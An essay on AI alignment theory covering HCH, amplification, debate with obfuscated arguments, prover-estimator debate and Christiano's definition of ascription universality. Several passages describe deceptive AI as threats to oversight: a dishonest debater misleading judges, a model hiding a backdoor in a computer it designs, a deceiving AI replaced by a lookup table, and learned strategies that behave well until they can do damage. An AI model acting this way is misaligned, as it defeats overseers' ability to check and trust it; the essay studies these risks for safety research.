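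A short calculation explains why voting is so effective. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. For 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives the following results.

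| Required lead k | Average answers per move | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

So with checks, a tree of fallible workers that was certain to fail becomes almost certain to succeed, for only about four times the work. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least when the pieces are small and the mistakes are random.

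But voting works only if the right answer is more popular than any wrong one. If 60% of answers make the same mistake and 40% are right, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct result to about 16%. This matters a great deal for HCH because its members are all the same person, with the same blind spots. If H always answers the same question in the same way, as the definition with a budget assumes, then asking again and voting achieves nothing. H would have to ask different questions to establish the same fact, for example by checking a multiplication with a division.

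The experiment also did not test whether good ways to divide a question can be found, which is the part of HCH that people disagree about most. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that somebody had already defined the steps, and they describe how to discover good divisions automatically as an open question. The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution made of identical small steps, unlike almost any question someone would want to put to HCH.

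The final answer may be wrong even if each person does something sensible with the information they have, because nobody can see the whole tree of questions and answers. Ought suggests giving H a command that turns the entire tree into data, which further copies of H can inspect. But people would still have to understand a huge computation while each looks at only a small part of it. If they could do that well, the original tree might not have gone wrong.

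### Long arguments with hidden flaws

Checking an argument is even harder when somebody wants it to look right. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They countered several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. They didn't find a fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

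They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published them. An honest debater can establish that the number has smaller factors by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.
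3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that the first or the second claim must be false. But to say which, the debater would have to know roughly where the factors are, and anyone who could repeatedly pick out the false claim could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof has a mistake in it somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, those steps will probably all be correct.

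Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test. They worry more about a general recipe that worked on all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. After ten such subclaims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the dishonest debater has almost certainly made a false claim that helps the argument, without knowing which one it is.

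Honest arguments about the same questions looked much the same. Two of them had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any one of many steps could have invalidated the conclusion. To favour the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which is probably too much to expect. Spot checks don't help much either. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, someone who checks a thousand steps at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

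HCH has no dishonest debater, and with a large enough budget it could check every one of the million steps. The problem is more serious for the systems that developers could build. A trained model approximates the tree without computing most of it, and in max-HCH an optimiser searches for whatever gets the best evaluation, which could be an obfuscated argument. This is why Barnes and Christiano consider the problem a possible limit on amplification as well as on debate. They had hoped that either method could establish anything supported by an argument that people can follow step by step, however long. They now think that people can trust an argument only if it is short compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They think many important decisions have no such argument.

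The same limit has a formal version. Debate can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, and allowing cross-examination extends this to a larger class, but both proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the class shrinks to MA. This is roughly the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a complete written proof that a fast checker, possibly using random numbers, can verify. For these problems, an elaborate debate has little advantage over writing down the proof and checking it.

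Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a partial solution by changing what the debaters do. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the flaw. Alice must then choose a subclaim, say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither can locate a mistake, Bob wins.

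In the factoring example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. Her conclusion requires both to be true, so it now looks unlikely. To defend it, she would have to say which probability is too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are any more than Bob does. These rules penalise Alice for creating a problem that nobody can solve.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with about as much computation as she uses. Guaranteeing that an honest Alice wins is harder. Suppose she has a correct argument with 100 independent steps, all of them necessary, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. Each probability looks reasonable, but together they make the conclusion only 37% likely. Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities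 of its parts change slightly. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can be stable. For example, someone can use a large set of tests to show that a program works, and a doubt about any one test makes little difference.

The first version of the proof contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error and repaired the theorem in the July 2026 version. Barnes and Christiano most wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The protocol doesn't provide one, and it rejects both kinds if they are unstable. This protects the judge from being misled, but it also excludes some true conclusions. How many it excludes depends on how often a true conclusion has a stable argument that the prover can find, which researchers will have to determine by experiment.

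### Whether enough copies can reach any conclusion

Even if people can divide questions, recombine the answers and control their mistakes, there could be conclusions that no number of them would reach. The hope that there are none comes partly from an analogy with computers. A very simple machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so a better processor only makes it faster. People may likewise be above a threshold beyond which greater intelligence mainly saves time. Christiano expects that people, even those with only a short time each, "will eventually converge to good enough answers" to the questions humanity faces.

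Yudkowsky objects by imagining a Go program whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Someone trains a network to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 rounds, runs the program onward from there, and trains again. This saves time, but it doesn't get past the point where the program stops improving, because nothing outside the program indicates which moves are better. AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, did improve through a similar cycle, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game. HCH has no such score and can rely only on what H thinks.

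Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, and doesn't regard this as much of a limitation. How limiting it is depends on the person. Yudkowsky would expect good things from a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos. He is much less confident about people of below-average intelligence who live for one day each, and doubts that they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

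The proofs about complexity classes don't settle this, because they would still work if H were replaced by Yudkowsky's example of an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The dog would never discover anything on its own. For the fourth premise to hold, H must also be good enough at choosing which computations to carry out and at recognising when a method isn't working.

Logical induction shows what a guarantee of steady improvement could look like. A logical inductor runs a kind of betting market on mathematical claims, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7. The traders are computer programs with different strategies, and the market's prices serve as probabilities. Traders who bet well gain influence over the prices. The theory guarantees that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, so any mistake such a trader could exploit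 for ever eventually disappears. A logical inductor also provably trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

In Demski's comparison of the two, each trader is a strategy for using something like HCH to answer questions. One strategy might divide every question into cases, while another might look for a similar question with a known answer. Nobody knows at first which is better, but the market learns this from feedback. HCH would then correspond to the market at a single moment. All its copies have the methods that H had at the start, and a larger budget lets them apply those methods more widely but doesn't teach them better ones. Adding another level doesn't help, because a person who consults HCH is already HCH. H could ask some copies to try several methods on questions with known answers and report which worked best, but nothing in the definition of HCH ensures that H will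 think of this.

Christiano described the difference as one between deliberation and trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it selects strategies that do well on whatever the test measures, which may not be what anyone wants. Some of these strategies may have aims of their own and behave well only until they have enough influence to do damage. Deliberation takes its aims from the person who begins it, and if that person reasons well enough, they may be able to keep such strategies from taking hold, but nobody knows whether deliberation works.

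Demski thought this contrast too sharp. Someone who considers several hypotheses and shifts their confidence towards those that predict best is both deliberating and learning by trial and error. But even if HCH did gain some of the guarantees of logical induction, those guarantees apply only in the long run, so we still wouldn't know how long it takes for the answers to become good enough to use.

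## What it means to say that a computation believes something

To tell whether HCH knows as much as another system, we need a way to say what each of them believes. This is hard when the other system is a chess program or a neural network that doesn't answer questions. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines HCH's beliefs as the answers it gives when asked, but credits any other computation, C, with every belief that some reasonable method would find in C.

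If someone asks HCH whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", then that answer is HCH's belief about twin primes. Christiano doesn't think asking is a good way to identify beliefs in general, because it would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish or who lies. But it suits HCH, since people can only use what HCH tells them. If HCH somehow knew a bridge would collapse but said it was safe, that knowledge wouldn't help anyone.

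Asking C what it believes would be too lenient. Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter of January 2020 that a system that deliberately hides a belief won't report it, but we shouldn't conclude from its silence that it lacks the belief. For example, C might design a computer with a backdoor and never mention the backdoor. Counting C's hidden beliefs makes the comparison deliberately unfair to HCH. If HCH still does better, C can't be relying on anything that HCH wouldn't tell us about.

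### Ways to find beliefs in a computation

Christiano gives examples of ascription procedures, which are rules for attributing beliefs to a computation, but no general definition. The simplest procedure treats C's answers as its beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) does this with language models, attributing a belief to a model if the model consistently states it when asked directly. One can also look for beliefs that would explain the answers. If C says that the bank will be shut tomorrow, that no post will come and that the trains will run a Sunday timetable, it probably believes that tomorrow is a public holiday.

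A chess program only makes moves, but if we assume that it is trying to win, we can work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense. It may believe that Black wins a particular line of play, or it may believe something more general. For example, if it gives up a pawn to gain four moves but not to gain two, we could infer that it believes a pawn is worth three moves. If we instead assume that the program is trying to play like a human, we could infer beliefs about what humans do from the same moves. Christiano doesn't choose between these interpretations, so HCH has to match both.

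Another procedure is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 for the number 113327, which is prime, and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. Then we can say that C knows that 113327 is prime. A program that always outputs 1 would not count as knowing this, because it would have output 1 even if the number had been composite. If C would only probably have output 0, we can say it knows that the number is "probably prime".

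But 113327 couldn't have been composite, so it isn't clear what C would have output if it had been. We could try C on other numbers, but the result depends on which ones. For example, a program that outputs 1 for odd numbers that don't end in 5, and 0 for all others, is right about 113325 but wrong about 113321, which is 13 × 8717. Whether it would have output 0 if 113327 were composite depends on which of these numbers we imagine 113327 resembling. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this procedure precise.

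All these procedures also work on parts of C. If one part arranges data in memory so that the program runs quickly, we can ask what that part must believe about how the program will use the data. We can also apply the procedures to C's behaviour under particular conditions. For example, a system that answers the same questions differently in English and Spanish has two sets of beliefs, and HCH has to match each set.

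### The ascription must not do the hard work

Without some limit on how we ascribe beliefs, we could credit any computation with any knowledge. Christiano's test for a reasonable procedure is that the ascription itself must not do the "hard work". Shah applies this to a program that answers "yes" to every question. Asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the program correctly answers a question that occupied mathematicians for more than 350 years. But it would also say yes if asked whether the theorem was false. Anyone who counts the first answer as a belief and ignores the second must already know which is right.

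A commenter asked Christiano whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that there doesn't have to be a fact of the matter. We can credit the program with any fixed beliefs, even about what pleases God, without making it harder to match, because nothing it does makes those beliefs likely to be true. However, it outputs 5370 for 351 + 5019 because that is the sum, so HCH has to know the sum too. A computation is hard to match only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

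So it hardly matters whether we say the first program believes Fermat's Last Theorem, because we have no reason to trust its answer. The test matters more when the procedure for ascribing beliefs is a powerful computation. Suppose we encode chess positions as pairs of numbers, let the adding program add them, and look up each sum in a codebook that lists a good move. The resulting beliefs about chess would be accurate, but only because somebody had used a strong chess engine to write the codebook.

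Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which someone labels the states of a waterfall so that its motion counts as playing chess. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson points out that to choose a move using the waterfall, a player would need an efficient way to turn a position into a starting state of the waterfall, and the final state into a move. He conjectures that any program that played chess with the waterfall's help could play equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. More generally, calling two computations equivalent means something only if a computer too weak to perform either one could translate between them.

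This suggests checking an ascription by taking C away and seeing whether the procedure can still produce the beliefs. The check works only for large families of questions, because anyone can write the answer to a single question into the procedure. The same question also belongs to many families. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, which people find hard as a question about large numbers in general but easy as a question about numbers that end in 0.

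Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they test whether a neural network uses a certain algorithm. They look for a translation between the network's internal state and the algorithm's steps, then change the state and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. It also reports perfect matches in language models with random, untrained settings on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, which untrained models can't do.

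Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it may miss information that a network actually stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. They found that simpler translations were enough as training went on, as we would expect if the network was gradually learning to do computation that the translation had been doing.

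*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses other criteria from philosophy, under which an internal state represents a fact only if it carries information about the fact, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. These criteria rule out the program that always says yes, because its answer carries no information. But we can't use them to choose an initial interpretation, because to say that a state is wrong, we must already prefer one interpretation to another that fits the system's behaviour exactly.

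### Whether behaviour settles what a system believes

In a comment on Christiano's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the procedures amount to deducing a system's beliefs from its outputs, which he said is impossible in general. He argued that our interpretation would determine what the system believes, so we would be "prescribing beliefs" rather than discovering them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already proved something similar about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the opposite of what it requires. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't tell us which description is right, because reversing both the goal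 and the planner makes the description hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

The argument also applies to beliefs. A chess program that gives up its queen may want to win and believe the sacrifice works, or want to lose and believe the sacrifice fails.

Christiano's definition avoids part of this objection by requiring HCH to match the beliefs under every reasonable interpretation, so nobody has to find the single correct one. Once HCH has matched the chess program's beliefs under the sensible interpretation, the reversed interpretation adds nothing more to match. The procedures can look inside C as well as at its outputs. But Armstrong's point still applies to the word "reasonable", since we can't tell from observation alone which interpretations to allow.

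Later work shows how much we can learn if we assume that we know a system's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals made up of several steps. They give an agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together, and its choice indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of any result of an action, with an error of at most

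√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a result has probability 1/2 and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. But if the agent cares only about the next step, we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, because the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

This result concerns the real probabilities, so it shows what information the agent's behaviour contains, not what the agent thinks. To recover the agent's own model of the world, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to that model. They also point out that older theorems can assign beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random, even though such an agent needn't have learned anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a related point about thermostats.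 A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rearranged those mechanisms would need to keep track of what each one does.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal what it believes about a new situation, even if we know its goal and it understands its present surroundings perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI that knows how well two treatments work for its current patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, and two models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, so the AI would choose the second. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first.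 Nothing the AI has done so far shows which model it has.

We could instead look inside the system, but it is easy to misread what we find there. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss *probes*, which are small models used to predict, from a language model's internal state, whether the language model takes a sentence to be true. One kind of probe was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. On sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe was probably detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

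Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate on settled facts and consistent across different wordings. It should also take the same form whatever the subject, and the model should use it to produce its output. A state can meet these standards to different degrees, so we can use them to compare claims about what a model believes, but not to determine exactly which claims are reasonable.

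### The lookup table

Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) describes a hypothetical AI that is deceiving its programmers and is replaced with a table of its outputs for every possible input. The table gives the same deceptive answers but does no reasoning, so if we look for hidden beliefs by examining its reasoning, we will find none and might wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

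Nobody expects an AI to be an enormous table, but training could have a similar effect. For example, a powerful amplified system that trains a smaller model could do the harmful reasoning itself and leave only the results in the smaller model.

Christiano replied that the table is easy for HCH to match, and that we can ignore the reasoning behind it when we judge the table alone. The training process that produced the table may be hard to match, and HCH should compete with that process. Similarly, a printed list of primes includes 113327 only because whoever compiled it did the calculation, so the knowledge belongs to the list and its compiler together.

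This answers the objection but makes HCH's task harder, because training a model takes far more computation than running it once, and HCH needs much more computation to match it. Hubinger adds that researchers might understand everything inside a finished model and still be unable to guarantee that it hides nothing, unless they understood its training equally well.

### Doing without the word "belief"

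One researcher proposed removing the word "belief" from Christiano's definition, because the post uses it in several senses, none of which is quite the usual one. The researcher would instead list the facts, written as ordinary sentences, that shape what a computation does.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) supports the complaint about ordinary usage by arguing that carrying information isn't enough for belief. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but a tree has no beliefs about rain. A system can also represent a claim without believing it. A chess program, for example, represents many lines of play that it rejects.

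The new wording avoids some confusion but doesn't solve the main problem. The list must exclude facts that don't influence what the computation does, so the proposal needs a theory of which facts cause which actions, and it doesn't provide one. This is much the same problem as working out what C would have done if 113327 had been composite. Christiano never assumed that C's beliefs resemble a person's, so the choice of word matters less than the choice of procedures.

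### Where to draw the line

Christiano says that the meaning of "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition, and uses examples to show what it should include. Some cases remain unclear, such as when C simulates every atom in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation may contain enough information to tell whether Alice is angry, but finding that information among the atoms could be most of the work. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure gives C beliefs about Alice and Bob.

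If we allow too many procedures, HCH may fail the comparison merely because it lacks information that C could never use. With too few, it could pass despite lacking information that C relies on when it acts.

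## When one set of beliefs dominates another

Once we have ascribed beliefs to a computation C, we can ask whether HCH's beliefs are at least as good. No reasoner, however well informed, can pass the simplest test, which is to be closer to the truth than C on every question, because learning a true fact usually makes some false claims look more likely.

Suppose a die has landed on 2, but nobody has seen it. Ann gives each number a probability of 1/6. Ben does the same until he learns that the number is even. He then raises his probability for 2 to 1/3, which is an improvement, but he also raises his probability for 4 to 1/3. Ann is now closer to the truth about whether the die shows 4, although Ben knows everything she knows and more. A computation that knows nothing can also beat a good reasoner on a single question by guessing.

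Counting observations doesn't work either, because two reasoners can have the same data and draw different conclusions. Anyone can look at 113327, but only some people will have worked out that it is prime. Christiano considered comparing knowledge instead, but didn't know how to define knowledge or justified belief. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore compares beliefs by which side an observer would trust after hearing from both.

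### The definition

One set of beliefs, E₁, dominates another, E₂, from the viewpoint of an observer E if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" condition Φ.

We can think of E₁ and E₂ as two endless tables that list an expected value for every quantity. E₁[X] is the entry for X in the first table. X might be the number of trains that run late tomorrow, or a claim that counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of such a claim is its probability. "Bounded" means that X always lies between two fixed numbers, which ensures that its expected value exists.

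Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, for example that E₁'s estimate of X is about 0.2 and E₂'s is about 0.7. The left side of the equation is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects E₁'s estimate to be. If Φ includes E₁'s estimate, the observer has to adopt it. Since the equation must hold for every nice Φ, nothing the observer could learn about E₂ would be a reason to depart from E₁.

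Christiano calls Φ "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and *open* in a technical sense. When an open condition holds, you can confirm it by checking finitely many entries, each to a limited precision. For example, "E₁ puts X between 0.19 and 0.21" is open, but "E₁ puts X at exactly 0.2" and "the two tables agree everywhere" are not.

This restriction is meant to avoid paradoxes when X depends on E₁'s own answers. For example, let X be 1 if E₁'s answer for X is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If E₁ answers 0.3, X is 1, and if it answers 0.8, X is 0, so E₁ is always off by at least 1/2. An observer who learns that E₁'s answer is below 1/2 knows that X is 1 and can't agree with E₁.

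The paradox disappears if X changes continuously with E₁'s answer. For example, if a machine sets X to 1 with probability 1 − E₁[X], E₁ can answer 1/2 and be right. Christiano describes continuity as the minimum plausible condition for avoiding a paradox. Restricting Φ isn't enough, because "E₁'s answer is below 1/2" is already an open condition. X also has to depend continuously on E₁'s answers, or not depend on them at all. Christiano calls such cases tricky and isn't sure the definition is exactly right.

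### Two signals about one bit

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Two signals report the result with independent errors. The weaker is right 70% of the time and the stronger 80%. Ann sees only the weaker signal, Ben sees only the stronger, and Cleo sees both. The observer knows how reliable the signals are but has seen neither.

Suppose the weaker signal is 1 and the stronger is 0. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if X is 1, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if X is 0. So Cleo assigns X = 1 a probability of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 7/19, or about 0.37. The table lists everyone's probability for X = 1 in all four cases.

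| Weaker signal | Stronger signal | How often | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 19% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 19% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 31% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Cleo dominates Ann. An observer who learns that Ann says 0.7 and Cleo says 0.37 also concludes 0.37, since Cleo has already used Ann's signal. The equation also holds when the observer knows less. An observer who learns only that Ann says 0.7 gives X = 1 a probability of 0.7. Cleo will say 0.90 with probability 62% and 0.37 with probability 38%, which averages to 0.7.

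Ben doesn't dominate Ann, even though his signal is better. An observer who learns that Ann says 0.7 and Ben says 0.2 can infer both signals and arrive at a probability of 0.37, rather than Ben's 0.2. Ben is more accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.16 against Ann's 0.21, but Ann knows something he doesn't. Similarly, HCH could be much better informed than C overall and still fail to dominate it, if C's beliefs reflected one useful piece of information that HCH's didn't.

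Even when Cleo's beliefs dominate Ann's, Ann's are sometimes closer to the truth. When the weaker signal is 1 and the stronger is 0, 7 out of 19 cases still have X = 1, and in those cases Ann's 0.7 is closer than Cleo's 0.37. But the observer can't tell in advance which cases these are.

The observer's trust also depends on how each computation reached its answers. Suppose one program calculates the billionth decimal digit of √2 and gets 7, while another just prints 7. An observer who hasn't done the calculation should trust only the first, even though both outputs are correct. So dominance depends on what the observer knows about each computation, and two computations that give all the same answers can differ in whether they dominate a third.

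### What the observer's trust is worth

The definition requires only that the observer believe E₁ is better informed, not that the belief be true. Christiano argues that this is enough for the intended use. If HCH dominates C from our viewpoint and C forms a plan to trick HCH, we don't expect the plan to succeed. It may still succeed, but people worry about AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad, and dominance would remove one of those reasons.

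Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked whether "expect" here meant a probability above one half. Christiano meant something stronger: if C is secretly planning something and HCH can't tell, then learning about the plan should give us no evidence that anything bad is about to happen. If C has hidden a working backdoor in a computer it designed, HCH knows about it. If C exploits a predictable flaw in HCH's reasoning, such as overlooking certain kinds of consequence, HCH knows about that too. So if HCH still reasons that way, it has in some sense endorsed doing so.

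Christiano accepts that C will sometimes get lucky with an assumption that looks silly to HCH but turns out to be true. Luck is a more serious problem if somebody tries many computations and keeps one that fools HCH. Christiano addresses this by counting the search as part of the computation that HCH has to dominate.

A drawback of the definition is that E₁ has to know everything the observer knows, even a random number the observer has just thought of. One commenter suggested a weaker condition that lets the observer know more than E₁, as long as nothing else about E₁ or E₂ matters once the observer has heard E₁'s answer for X.

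Christiano replied with a counterexample, which we can put in terms of money. The observer has secretly chosen the second of two boxes by tossing a coin. E₁ and E₂ both include the fact that the first box contains £10 and the second £30, but not which box was chosen. Let X be the amount in the chosen box. E₁'s estimate of X is £20, the average. If the observer also learns E₁'s estimate for the second box, the observer concludes that X is £30. The extra information about E₁ therefore matters, and the weaker condition fails unless E₁ includes the result of the coin toss.

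Two observers can therefore reach different verdicts about the same system. A debate judged by Paul might pass from his viewpoint, but one judged by Alice can't unless he believes she knows everything he does. At best, Google's engineers could conclude that their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano points out that the same is true of any product.

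### The impoverished perspective

The observer's extra knowledge is a bigger problem when HCH is deliberately limited. Christiano would like to restrict what each person in HCH reads, because strange or complicated messages could make people behave badly. But people have some knowledge and skills that they can use only when they see a lot of information at once. A restricted HCH would lack these, so it couldn't dominate anything from the viewpoint of someone who has them.

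Christiano gets around this by judging the restricted HCH from an "impoverished" perspective, that of an observer who lacks the same knowledge and skills that it lacks. Wei Dai objected that people shouldn't by default trust an observer who knows less than they do, and that Christiano had given no reason to. In reply, Christiano imagined convincing someone that, if they didn't know much chemistry, they would expect an AI to turn out well. He thought that person should be fairly happy, even though the AI might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen.

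This reassurance depends on what knowledge is missing. If a system searches for plans that look good to people who know little chemistry, it may well find one with a chemical flaw, because the search removes only the flaws those people can see. Christiano said that having to reason from this impoverished perspective was a sign of a deficient definition, and he expected the definition to change before anyone relied on it. He also saw some appeal in the approach, since a proof that an AI is safe could never include everything its author knows.

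Christiano hopes for a better definition that doesn't depend on an observer, probably one that deals directly with what makes a belief justified. But he concedes that philosophers have long worked on very similar problems without making the kind of progress this would need.

### Deferring to experts

Philosophers have also studied when one person should adopt another's probabilities. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called *Reflection* for opinions that people expect to hold in the future. As Spohn (2023) states it, today's probabilities, conditional on tomorrow's having certain values, should have those same values. Someone who learned that tomorrow they will give rain a 25% chance should give it a 25% chance now.

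The rule has exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) says that most critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Spohn considers it well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

Other people's opinions raise the same issue. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts Haim Gaifman's term *expert* for an adviser whose probabilities someone adopts outright. If P is that person's probability and P′ is the adviser's, then for any claim H,

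P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H).

Christiano's definition treats E₁ as an expert in this sense, and adds that the observer must go on doing so after hearing from E₂.

Deferring to an expert means trusting both their information and their judgment, and Elga separates the two. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt the 5%, even if you think the forecaster reasons perfectly. You should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give after learning about the clouds. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat like this a *guru*, and the rule becomes

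P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | K),

where K is whatever you know and the adviser doesn't.

The same change would resolve the two-box example. E₁'s estimate of X is £20, but its estimate given that the coin chose the second box is £30, which matches the observer's. If the person asking a question also wrote down everything relevant that they knew, HCH could be a guru without knowing the observer's private facts in advance. This seems less useful for the restricted HCH, whose members lack skills as well as facts, because a skill is hard to write down and the note might be too long for anyone to read.

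Elga adds that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster predicts snow, you should expect snow, but if the forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that the forecaster has gone mad. Dominance doesn't allow this exception, because the equation has to hold whatever E₁'s estimates are.

Even a very reliable HCH would break the rule. Suppose HCH malfunctions on one question in a million, and one in a thousand of those malfunctions makes it assert a particular absurd claim. If the claim has a one in a trillion chance of being true, HCH will assert it because of a malfunction about a thousand times as often as because it is true. An observer who hears the assertion should therefore give the claim a probability of about 0.001, whatever confidence HCH expresses. So a real system could satisfy the definition only approximately, and the definition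 includes no threshold for how large a departure is acceptable.

### Advisers who are unsure of their own opinions

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, examine a different weakness of Reflection. They call an expert *modest* if it isn't certain what its own opinion is. Modesty is natural if the "expert" is, say, whatever your evidence supports, since you may be unsure what that is, though it sounds odd for a person.

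In one of their examples, there are two equally likely possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.9, and if b is true, the expert gives it 0.8. The expert is always closer to the truth than an observer who gives each 0.5. But an observer who learns that the expert gives 0.9 to a can infer that a is true, because if b were true, the expert would have given a only 0.2. The observer's probability for a should then be 1, not 0.9, so the expert fails the Reflection test.

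Some philosophers have revised the rule to say that you should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning its own opinions. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too weak. Suppose the expert gives the true possibility a probability of only 0.2, whichever it is. Once this expert learns its own opinions, it too can work out which possibility is true, so it passes the revised test, even though anyone who let it place their bets would lose every time.

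Christiano's equation has the same difficulty with modest experts as Reflection. Suppose someone asks HCH with a budget of n whether it would call a certain bridge safe at that same budget. HCH can't settle this by asking a copy about the bridge, because every copy has a smaller budget, so it may reasonably give a probability of 0.9. But an observer who has learned HCH's verdict on the bridge knows for certain what the answer is. The equation fails merely because HCH is unsure of its own answers. Avoiding this would mean excluding at least some questions about E₁ itself.

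Dorst and colleagues propose a rule based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities settle it than use your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. In Christiano's notation, it says that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | E₁[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. The first modest expert meets this condition, but the one that always favours the wrong answer does not.

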